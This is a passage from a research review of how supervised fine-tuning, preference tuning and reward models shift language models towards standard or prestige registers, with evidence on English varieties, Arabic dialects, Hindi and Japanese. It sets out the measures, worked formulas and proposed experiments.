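A base model often repeats its prompt, so when the prompt is in Egyptian Arabic, the model can look faithful to the dialect without having composed anything in it. Robinson and colleagues removed copies of the prompt before calculating ADI2. But the human raters judging dialect did not necessarily mark down copied text, and the team attributes part of the base model's advantage in those ratings to copying. The ADI2 comparison is therefore more trustworthy than the human ratings, though a filter for copies might still miss text that repeats the prompt with small changes.

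Base models also do a different task from assistants. Given a dialect tweet, a base model may continue with another tweet in the same dialect, since tweets on a page usually follow that pattern. An assistant tries to follow the instruction, and some of the instructions favour MSA. One was to write a potential exam question in essay format, and another was to rewrite a sentence for a general audience. An Egyptian teacher would probably write the exam question in MSA too, so an assistant could lose points for dialect by doing what the user wanted.

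The choice of instruction seems to have little effect. In Robinson and colleagues' analysis of replies from Command-R+, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, it accounted for only about 1.7% of the variation in ADI2, while the choice of dialect accounted for 11.5%. But that analysis compares instructions with one another, so it cannot correct for the more general difference between continuing a text and answering a person.

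Sampling temperature can also affect the comparison. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, GPT-3.5 Turbo used as a text-completion model came very close to human style at a temperature of 1, where the model chooses its words with some randomness. At a temperature of 0, where it always chooses the most probable word, it ranked second to last. A researcher who tested only one temperature could draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of tuning.

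Comparing a model after SFT with the same model after preference tuning avoids most of these problems. Both versions follow instructions and can receive the prompt in the same chat format.

### Separating the stages: early evidence on English dialects

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, were among the first to separate supervised fine-tuning from preference tuning in a study of dialect. They measured how well models understand dialect, not which register they write in. They used recordings of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player described a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other tried to guess it. The model read the transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to supply the word.

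The base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, got only about 5% and 8% right, with little difference between American, Nigerian and Indian English. Supervised fine-tuning improved results for all three varieties, but most for American English. One version of Mistral gained 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference tuning changed much less. It significantly improved Zephyr on American English and made no significant difference to Starling.

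SFT therefore seems to have caused most of the disparity. But the base models did the task so badly on every variety that their results could have hidden an existing advantage in interpreting American speakers.

Ryan and colleagues also found that an assistant does not always adopt the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans do, with rank correlations of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.85 with a 2023 one. But the Starling assistant's ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's and stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues think this is because questions about countries were rare during tuning. If they are right, a reward model could prefer MSA without making the assistant use more of it, as long as few of the tuning prompts were in Arabic.

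### Ten model lineages, stage by stage

In English, comparisons of register between base and finished models show the same tendency as the Command results. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, for instance, cites an experiment by Reinhart and colleagues (2025) in which the base version of Llama stayed much closer to human writing than the tuned version did. Kou and colleagues tested models after each stage of training, so their results provide detail that such comparisons lack.

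The study used 287 requests, such as requests for advice, explanations or small talk. Each was written with the same content in Standard American English, formal Standard English, informal Standard English and six other varieties: British, Australian, African American, Singapore and Appalachian English, and Nigerian Pidgin. The study tested 10 open model lineages on these requests, including OLMo 2 in four sizes, two OLMo 3 models, Tülu and Zephyr. For seven of the lineages, the comparison could start from the base model.

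Their main measure, the convergence ratio, takes three steps to calculate. A program first counts how often the features of a variety appear in the reply, as a share of the places where they could have appeared. It ignores quotations and any run of four words that also occurs in the request, so a model gets no credit for copying. The program then subtracts the same share for replies to the Standard American version. Finally, it divides the result by the difference between the two versions of the request:

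convergence ratio = difference between the replies ÷ difference between the requests

Suppose that informal requests use informal forms in 60% of the possible places, and standard versions of the same requests use them in 10%. If replies to the informal requests use them in 12% of places and replies to the standard versions in 10%, the ratio is (12 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.04, meaning that the replies changed 4% as much as the requests did. For features such as spelling, which may have few possible places in a reply, Kou and colleagues counted occurrences per 100 words instead.

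This is how far replies moved towards informal English in six of the lineages:

| Lineage (Kou and colleagues) | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.062 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
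| Tülu-3-8B | n/a | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.022 |

The fall from SFT to DPO is the best available evidence that preference tuning itself changes register, since it occurred in all 10 lineages and the prompt format stayed the same. The later reinforcement learning made little difference. The fall from SFT to DPO could only be small in absolute terms, though, because after SFT the models in the table were already moving no more than 8% of the way towards an informal user.

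The effect of SFT is much harder to establish, because the base model's score depends heavily on the prompt format. The base figures in the table come from prompts formatted as a transcript of a user talking with an assistant. With the chat format that the later versions use, base OLMo-2-7B scored 0.413 instead of 0.023. After SFT the model scored 0.039, which is a large drop from the first score but a slight rise from the second. Kou and colleagues counted a decline at this stage only if it held in all three formats they tried. For informal English, they found such a decline in three of the six lineages they tested this way.

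### Results that complicate the prestige explanation

After DPO, models in 9 of the 10 lineages matched British spelling less. A preference for prestige should have preserved British spelling, since British English is at the top of the ranking that Kou and colleagues used. The models seem to have moved towards one standard form of English, away from both prestigious and stigmatized alternatives. However, OLMo-2-7B still moved 14% of the way towards a formal request after DPO, compared with about 1% towards an informal one.

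The gap in how models treat prestigious and stigmatized varieties shrank with tuning in every lineage, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would grow after preference tuning. They measured the gap as the average ratio for British spelling and for formal and informal Standard English, minus the average for the stigmatized varieties. In OLMo-2-7B it fell from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. SFT accounted for more of the change than DPO in all seven lineages with a base model.

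Tuning also did little to sharpen the prestige order that the base models already showed. In OLMo-2-7B, the rank correlation between the amount of matching and the prestige ranking rose only from 0.78 to 0.85 after DPO. At least one other model family that Kou and colleagues tested, IBM's Granite 3.3, was an exception. Its base version matched Singapore English (0.136) and African American English (0.092) more than British spelling (0.076). The released version had the usual order, with British spelling at 0.064 and the other two near zero. Granite's prestige order therefore seems to have emerged during post-training, though the comparison does not show at which stage.

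Kou and colleagues tested another prediction, that tuned models would become more formal with dialect users. They compared replies to dialect users with replies to equally informal users of Standard English, and scored formality with an automatic ranker. A panel had judged 25 of 40 pairs of replies equally formal, and the ranker agreed with the panel on 12 of the other 15.

In base models, replies to dialect users were more formal in all 20 combinations of model and dialect. After SFT, they were significantly more formal in only 2 of 24 combinations and less formal in 4. After DPO, they were more formal in none and less formal in 19. The differences were small, for instance 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 for African American English in OLMo-2-7B. Preference tuning did not make these models more formal with dialect users in particular, but it could have made them more formal with everybody,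 which would not show up in a comparison between users.

### What the training update favours

Once a model gives nearly everybody the same standard reply, its output reveals little about whether training treated the varieties equally. Kou and colleagues therefore looked at probabilities as well. They took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and calculated how much a training stage had changed the log-probability of each, averaged over its tokens. From these changes they derived what they call a matching bonus:

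matching bonus = (change for the matching reply − change for the standard reply, given a request in the variety) − (the same difference, given a request in Standard English)

In an invented example, DPO sees its effect measured on two requests, one in African American English and one in Standard English. For the African American English request, training lowers the log-probability of a reply in African American English by 0.03 per token and raises that of a Standard English reply by 0.02, a difference of −0.05. For the Standard English request, the changes are −0.02 and +0.01, a difference of −0.03. The matching bonus is −0.05 − (−0.03) = −0.02. Training has made the dialect reply less likely for both users, but has reduced it more for the one who writes in the dialect.

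The bonus for African American English in OLMo-2-7B was −0.018 per token, which adds up to −1.8 over a reply of 100 tokens. Since *e* to the power of −1.8 is about 0.17, the odds of the dialect reply against the standard one were about a sixth of what they would have been if DPO had treated the two users alike. The bonus for African American English was negative in 9 of the 10 lineages, while the bonus for British and Australian spelling was not detectably negative in 9 of the 10.

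The exception, OLMo-2-32B, illustrates why the adjusted results differ from the raw ones. Its DPO stage strongly raised the probability of replies that had previously been unlikely. Dialect replies start out unlikely, so their probability rose, and the raw advantage of prestige spelling over the stigmatized varieties was −0.031. After adjusting for each reply's initial probability and length, Kou and colleagues got +0.012. The adjusted advantage averaged 0.020 per token across all the lineages.

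There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Kou and colleagues added the paired analysis after registering their plan, and the statistical model they had originally chosen gave a clearly positive effect in only 2 of the 10 lineages. The same pattern appeared at SFT, and in two of the OLMo 2 models the raw advantage was larger at SFT than at DPO (0.035 against 0.004 in the 1B model and 0.032 against 0.014 in the 7B model). The cause of the advantage for prestige spelling is therefore not specific to preference comparisons, and may be that assistants' training data contain far more standard text than dialect.

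The models could still write dialect after tuning, as Command-R+ could in Arabic. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B after DPO to reply in African American English, it used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 0.9% by default. Tuning also does not always remove a stigmatized variety. Five commercial chatbots moved between 12% (GPT-5.3) and 50% (Kimi K2.5) of the way towards users who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin, far more than any tuned open model did, but they hardly matched African American English at all. Prestige alone would not predict this difference, since both varieties are in the lowest tier of the ranking.

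### Hindi, Japanese and other languages

A search for similar comparisons in Hindi and Japanese found none. The Hindi evidence comes from finished models. For example, *The Invisible Gap* (2026) reports very formal romanized Hindi from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outside English and Arabic, the closest match is *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, which covers Czech as well as English but does not isolate the effect of preference tuning either.

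Researchers could send Hindi or Japanese prompts to the open model lineages that Kou and colleagues used, since every stage is public. But developers tuned some of these models almost entirely on English. Ryan and colleagues found that the SFT data were 99.9% English for Zephyr and 86.9% English for Tülu 2. Japanese made up 1.6% of the Tülu 2 data, and neither Hindi nor Arabic was among the ten most common languages. A change in the register of these models' Hindi would mostly reflect what they had learned from English. To test the effect of Hindi preferences, researchers would need a model whose developers had tuned it on substantial Hindi data and released the version from before preference tuning.

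One experiment shows that preference tuning can move Japanese away from a written style when developers choose the data for that purpose. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) aimed to make a voice assistant's replies sound natural when spoken, because written and spoken Japanese differ considerably. Combining DPO with SFT made the replies much more suitable for speech, while performance on a text benchmark stayed largely the same. Giving DPO more weight strengthened the effect. Any drift towards the high register would therefore depend on the preferences in the data and not on the method alone.

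## Experiments on raters, reward models and transfer between languages

How far preference tuning shifts a model's register depends on what the judges prefer, how strongly they prefer it, and how much the training lets the model change. In theory, even a preference that barely shows in individual choices can become a model's usual way of writing. Experiments on English-speaking raters and on reward models give some evidence of such preferences, but it is weaker than the headline results suggest. Nobody seems to have run the most informative experiment in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese or Korean yet.

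### From a slight taste to a strong default

Reward models and DPO usually rely on the same assumption about how judges choose, called the Bradley-Terry model. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes it as the basis of DPO. Each reply has a reward *r*, and the chance that a judge picks reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

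P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters compare a formal and a casual reply that are equally good, and pick the formal one 55% of the time. The formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20.

Training then looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the version after SFT. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). If the formal and casual replies are the only options, with *q* as the starting probability of the formal one and *p* as its probability after training, the quantity to maximize is:

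p × r_formal + (1 − p) × r_casual − β × [p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives the optimum:

p ÷ (1 − p) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × e^((r_formal − r_casual) ÷ β)

Training multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap ÷ β), where β is the penalty weight. With a gap of 0.20 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 2.0, and even odds become about 7.4 to 1 against the casual reply. The trained model would then write the casual reply only 12% of the time, although raters chose it 45% of the time.

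The result is very sensitive to the penalty weight. This table shows how often the model would write formally at the optimum if it started at 50%:

| Raters who pick the formal reply | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 52.4% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on how formal the SFT model already was. With the 55% taste and a weight of 0.1, a model that began at 9 to 1 in favour of formal replies would end at about 67 to 1, while one that began at 1 to 9 would still write casually slightly more than half the time. A small taste would therefore remove the largest share of casual replies where the SFT model already wrote few of them.

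### Why real training may fall short of the optimum

The calculation assumes that the two replies differ only in register, that the gap is the same for every prompt, that the reward model has learned it exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real replies differ in accuracy, length and much else, so a reward model could miss a small preference for formality, or exaggerate it if the formal replies also tend to be better. An average of 55% could also come from raters who strongly prefer formality in a business letter and slightly dislike it in a chat. Training with a reward model that learned this pattern would not make chat replies more formal.

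Training also stops long before the optimum when the penalty is very small. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used a penalty weight of 0.01 for reinforcement learning. At the optimum, that weight would turn the 55% preference into odds of about 500 million to 1, which is too extreme to expect from two passes through the data.

Preference tuning sometimes barely changes the model. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026) describes DPO on 6,750 Arabic preference pairs with a weight of 0.1. DPO loss starts at ln 2 (about 0.693) because the model is identical to its starting version at that point. After 844 steps the loss was still close to that value, and the model favoured the chosen reply in only 48% of pairs.

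The direct evidence of amplification concerns formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all examples with lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. Adding pairs in which the reply with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. DPO made an assistant use more lists and bold text, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. The effect was stronger in methods where the reward model keeps scoring new replies as the assistant changes.

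The preference in these pairs was rare but perfectly consistent, whereas the one in the worked example is common but weak. Lists are also much easier to recognize than register. When Kou and colleagues added dialect pairs to a model's preference data, the model's replies changed only once those pairs made up a third of the data.

### Do raters prefer the words that models overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, returned to the question that their test with 201 people in India had left open. They first looked for words that become more common during post-training. They gave the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each model continue them, which produced more than two million words per model.

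"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9, and "necessitate" from 0.6 to 9.6. The very large percentage increases are unreliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the whole Base collection. The list also includes topic words such as "radar". But Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

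Juzek and Ward attribute the difference mainly to learning from preferences, because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse. The comparison cannot confirm this, since the Instruct model went through both stages. Kou and colleagues' results for individual stages suggest that SFT may change style.

The second part of the study tested the raters. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too long or short, or that contained notorious words such as "delve". They scored the rest by the number of newly common words in each, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract and kept 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths.

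The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workers whom AI companies often hire. They asked each person to judge 20 pairs of texts. Almost half of the participants were excluded because they failed attention checks, answered too quickly or completed too few items, which left 4,039 ratings. The raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, significantly different from 50% (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

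However, that test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated many pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for this, which gave an estimate of 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2. But this z-score compares the estimate with zero. It implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, and the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence of a small preference, and weaker evidence than the chi-square result implies.

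The results for "nuanced" also fit the explanation poorly. The word had the largest increase, yet raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have noticed the word and reacted against it, as they seem to do with "delve". If so, we cannot infer from today's raters what raters preferred when Meta trained the model.

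A 52.4% preference could still matter, since training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would turn even odds into 2.6 to 1. But that shift applies to all the words in a high-scoring abstract taken together, while "nuanced" alone became more than 80 times as common. Both versions were scientific abstracts, so the experiment tested a preference for certain words within formal writing, and raters might not want the same words in everyday advice.

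### Reward models and dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with pairs of texts that differed in dialect. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, each with a chosen and a rejected reply, and used a program to rewrite everything in African American English. The program first changed the grammar, then changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

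All 17 reward models gave higher scores to the standard English replies, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model scored a standard reply higher than a dialect one, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Training an assistant on these scores would therefore reward it for answering dialect users in standard English. The reward models also agreed with the original human choices less often on dialect text, by 4 percentage points on average.

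The results were different for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, mostly tweets and their standard English equivalents. Six models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts had no prompts, which is unusual input for a reward model. But speakers had rated the program's spelling changes only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the large effect in the first experiment may be a penalty for text that looks wrong.

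Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller and less consistent effects in ten newer reward models. Yang kept the answer the same and changed the dialect of the question. Scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning problems, but all the differences were small. Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts. Changing the question does not test which dialect a reward model scores higher in an answer, and single words are a poor substitute for full answers. Still, Yang's results suggest that reward models do not give lower scores to every sign of dialect.

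AI judges seem to mark down casual language. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how two models graded work in mathematics, programming and essay writing when only the style changed. The models penalised informal wording most heavily in every subject, even when told to ignore it. Outside English, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associated dialect texts with negative traits more strongly than they did standard German with artificial errors. Odd spelling alone is therefore less likely to explain such judgements, although the study did not ask models to choose between replies.

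Judges might also favour standard language because it is familiar. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier work in which human preference data favoured familiar text. Their own experiment followed two model families through training, as both writers and judges of short stories. Training made the stories more predictable, but the judges' preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point. The data could not rule out growth of about 5 points for the story pairs that differed most. By the formula above, a preference of that size could have a large effect.

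### Two routes into other languages

A preference-tuned model could favour formal Arabic or Hindi because it learned to prefer formality from English preference data, or because judges rewarded the high register in those languages. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | English tastes carried across | Local high register rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the taste | Comparisons of English replies, used directly or in translation | Comparisons in the language itself, by speakers or AI judges |
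| Necessary condition | The model treats formality in different languages as partly the same thing | Judges choose the high version when the content is equal |
| Effect of tuning on English pairs alone | Other languages become more formal too | Little or no change in other languages |
| Effect of changing the local judges | Little | Potentially large |

The first route requires preference tuning to transfer between languages. Before 2024, the few attempts at multilingual preference tuning had mostly used translated English data, with poor results. Dang and colleagues began with Aya 23 8B, a model with SFT in 23 languages but no preference tuning, and trained it on replies to 50,000 English prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned model's answers in the other 22 languages with those of the original. The tuned model won 42.9% of comparisons and lost 40.9% after DPO, and won 46.3% and lost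 39.3% after reinforcement learning. Training on five languages worked better: the model won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5% in the 18 languages that were not in the preference data.

Training on English comparisons changed how the model answered in languages for which it had no preference data. Dang and colleagues did not measure register, so the changes could have been in accuracy, length or tone. If GPT-4 Turbo favoured formal replies, more formality would also have counted as an improvement.

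More recent work has confirmed that training in one language transfers to others. *CroCo* (2026) reports consistent gains across most languages from a reward model trained only on English preferences, as long as it was built on a multilingual model. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models separately in 11 languages and found that much of the improvement carried over to other languages, though less so for Swahili and Telugu. English was often not the best language to train on. These results also concern performance, so it is still an assumption that a preference for formality transfers.

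*CroCo* gives a reason why English reward models work in other languages. DPO uses only the difference in reward between two replies, so it does not matter if a reward model generally scores one language higher than another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that one reward model's median score on a safety test was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. This gap would cancel out in ordinary Hindi training, because both replies are in Hindi. But an Egyptian user's question could have one candidate reply in MSA and another in dialect. If the reward model scored the two varieties on different scales, DPO would treat the difference as a preference. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

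Developers do use English comparisons to train models in other languages. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) started from 150,000 English pairs to build a Hebrew model's DPO data, and *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate English pairs. Translation could transfer a preference for formal replies even if the model itself did not generalize across languages, because a formal and a casual English reply might become a formal and a casual Hindi reply. If the translator made both replies formal, however, the pair would give DPO no direct signal to prefer formal Hindi, and only SFT on the translations would teach the model to copy their register.

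The second route depends on people and AI judges who work in the language itself. It is plausible because Ferguson observed that listeners preferred speeches in the high variety, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that hurried raters may rely on superficial features. Arabic raters might also choose MSA because they understand it better than an unfamiliar dialect, not because they value it more. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) notes that projects commonly assign Arabic annotators at random, regardless of dialect, so a Moroccan might have to choose between an MSA reply and an Egyptian one.

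Local preference data can also fail to test which register people prefer. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) collected preferences about culturally appropriate behaviour in 22 Arab countries and included a step to verify the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). If both replies in a pair are in MSA, the comparison can't show whether people would have preferred dialect.

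The amount of data in each variety may also affect which one a model favours. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic-centred system, reports that the model defaulted to whichever of Arabic and English had more DPO examples. A preference dataset with far more MSA than dialect might similarly lead a model to favour MSA, regardless of what the raters preferred.

### The missing test

A search of preprints found no study that tests whether reward models or AI judges rate high-register replies differently from matched everyday ones in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese or Korean, though the search for Hindi was brief. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) lists RLHF as a possible cause of models defaulting to MSA but does not test this.

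The nearest experiment is in Japanese. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) asked 1,536 native speakers and six models to rate the writers of emails. Some emails were by learners of Japanese, and the others were versions of those emails rewritten by native speakers. On a five-point scale, people rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency and 0.57 lower for status (how intelligent, competent and educated they seemed). All six models also rated the learners lower, and GPT-5.4's gap for status was 0.62. So AI judges can reproduce a social judgement from wording alone. But learners' emails differ from native ones in correctness, whereas *kau* and *kōnyū suru* are both correct, so the result does not show that people or models would prefer kango.

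Two other studies, both on Arabic, used parts of the necessary design. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight annotators score dialect output for fluency and separately for MSA formality. The formality score measured drift towards MSA, so nobody had to say which variety they preferred. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared the probabilities that pretrained models gave to matched sentences in MSA, Cairo Arabic and the Arabic of Upper Egypt. Reward models could score the same sentences if they were presented as replies.

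*LoCar* (2026) found that AI judges confused two polite Korean speech levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Their agreement with people rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when a program checked the verb endings, so a test in Korean should not rely on an AI judge to label the register.

A proper test would need native writers to answer each everyday question twice, once in a high register and once in an ordinary one, with the same facts, length and layout. Other speakers would check that both versions sound natural. In Japanese and Korean, both versions should use the same polite endings, and the ordinary Hindi versions should keep common English words. In Arabic, each dialect reply should go both to raters who speak that dialect and to raters who don't, which would help separate respect for MSA from difficulty with an unfamiliar dialect. The questions should range from a chat about dinner to a letter to a ministry,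 because a preference for the high version of the letter would be unsurprising.

People, AI judges and reward models would then all choose one text from each pair. Detecting a 55% preference reliably would take about 800 independent judgements, and a 52.4% preference about 3,400. Both numbers would be higher if the same people rated more than once.

Researchers would still need to train models to find out whether a preference for prestige registers changes what the models write. *DiaLLM* (2026) offers a precedent in English. Its DPO pairs use the dialect version as the chosen reply and the standard version as the rejected one. An Arabic or Hindi experiment could start from one SFT model and tune three copies, one on English pairs, one on local-language pairs with the raters' choices unchanged, and one on local-language pairs balanced so that neither register wins more often. If the copy tuned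 on English pairs became more formal in Arabic, that would support transfer. If only the copy tuned on the raters' unchanged choices became more formal, the local raters would be the more likely cause.

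## Audits of model output in Arabic, Hindi, Urdu and other languages

An audit examines what a finished model writes or understands, regardless of how it was trained. In Arabic, audits have found that most models struggle to write in a specified dialect, although the strongest do much better. Annotators have described some Hindi and Bengali output as too formal or bookish, but the studies did not count formal words. In Javanese, by contrast, models handle the casual register better than the formal one. Few of these audits let a model answer an ordinary question in its default register, so the results mostly measure ability rather than default behaviour.

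### Arabic: replying in a named dialect

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in MSA and Arabic Dialectal Dialogue* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) introduced ArabCulture-Dialogue, a collection of 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both MSA and the country's dialect. GPT-4o drafted the MSA versions, and native speakers revised them and translated them into dialect. Some of the dialect versions still follow MSA sentence structure, so even these human translations may be slightly more formal than real conversation.

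In one test, an English prompt gave models a dialogue and an utterance in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and asked them to continue the conversation with one reply, either in MSA or in a named dialect. GlotLID, a language identification program, then checked whether the reply was in the requested variety. In another test, models translated the conversations from MSA into dialect, and a program scored the dialectness of the translations from 0 to 1. The scores below come from a preprint of the study, *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*.

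| Model (Al Kautsar and colleagues) | Asked for MSA: reply identified as MSA | Asked for a dialect: reply identified as that dialect | Dialectness of translations into dialect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7% | 50.5% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 45.4% | 0.61 |
| ALLaM-7B | 82.7% | 36.3% | 0.46 |
| Jais-2-8B | 78.9% | 20.8% | n/a |
| Cohere Arabic 7B | 79.4% | 18.6% | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.0% | 16.4% | 0.53 |
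| SILMA-9B | 66.6% | 7.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 6.4% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.10 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 77.6% | 3.8% | 0.44 |
| Jais-7B-chat | 82.7% | 2.2% | 0.11 |
| Hala-9B | 87.4% | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| Human translators | n/a | n/a | 0.61 |

GlotLID classified about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies as being in the right dialect, and slightly fewer of GPT-5's. Of the other models, which all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, only ALLaM-7B scored above 21%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and the newer models that have since replaced them may do better.

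A reply that failed this check may have been in MSA or a neighbouring dialect, or GlotLID may have misidentified it. About 39% of the distinct words in the dialect conversations also appear in the MSA ones, so a single short reply may contain little that identifies a dialect. GlotLID also failed to recognize 28% of GPT-5's MSA replies as MSA, even though GPT-5's translations into MSA had the same low dialectness score as the human ones (0.03). In translations from MSA into dialect, GPT-5 matched the human translators' dialectness and Gemini exceeded it. Both models can therefore write in dialect when told to, so many of their failed replies were probably in the wrong dialect rather than in MSA.

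Hala-9B is the clearest case of a model that stays in MSA. Its translations scored 0.06 when the prompt asked for dialect and 0.05 when it asked for MSA. Jais-7B-chat did almost as badly at replying in dialect, but probably for another reason. Its translations scored 0.11 for dialect prompts and 0.51 for MSA prompts, the reverse of what the prompts asked for. The simplest explanation is that it left much of the input unchanged, which would not show a preference for MSA.

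High dialectness does not guarantee a usable translation either. Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B both scored above 0.5 for dialectness, but GPT-5, the judge, rated them below 2 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. GPT-5 may favour its own style, though. It rated its own translations into dialect 4.65 out of 5 for dialectal and regional correctness and the native speakers' translations only 4.26, yet it is unlikely to write 13 national dialects more correctly than people who grew up with them.

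These tests measure what a model can do when asked for a dialect by name. A model that can't write Moroccan Arabic on request won't write it by default either. But we can't infer from GPT-5's relative success how it would answer a Moroccan who writes in dialect without requesting a reply in it, which is closer to what AL-QASIDA tested with older models.

### Prestige among Egyptian dialects

Models might also favour some dialects over others because of their prestige. In Egypt, people associate Cairo Arabic with education and modern life, and stereotype the Sa'idi Arabic of Upper Egypt as rural and uneducated. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, from September 2026, tested whether models reflect this ranking.

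The researchers took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi speech and made 134 sets of three versions, one with a Sa'idi form, one with the Cairo equivalent, and one with a meaningless form of similar length. For example, they replaced the prefix that marks the future tense with *d-*, which doesn't mark the future in any Arabic dialect. They calculated how probable each version was under five models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, adjusting for length. The meaningless version shows whether a model treats Sa'idi as real but less likely Arabic or as an error.

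The Cairo version was the most probable about 80% of the time in four of the models, and 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. The meaningless version was the most probable about 2% of the time, or 11% in Llama. In the sets where the Cairo version ranked first, the Sa'idi version was still more probable than the meaningless one about 90% of the time. The models had therefore learned Sa'idi forms but assigned them lower probabilities than Cairo forms, even though the rest of the sentence usually came from a Sa'idi speaker and should have made a Sa'idi form more likely.

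The researchers attribute this apparent preference for prestige to a shortage of Sa'idi text online, where Cairo Arabic is much more common. They also point out that prestige can cause such a shortage, because people who expect others to look down on their dialect may avoid writing in it. Prestige could then affect a model through pretraining, even if no rater chose the prestigious version.

A separate comparison in the study fits the explanation based on quantity. It used parallel sentences in MSA and the dialects of Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan. Four of the five models most often gave the highest probability to MSA. The exception, NileChat-4B, favoured Egyptian Arabic. Its developers had continued its pretraining on Egyptian text, which apparently reversed the order even though MSA's prestige had not changed.

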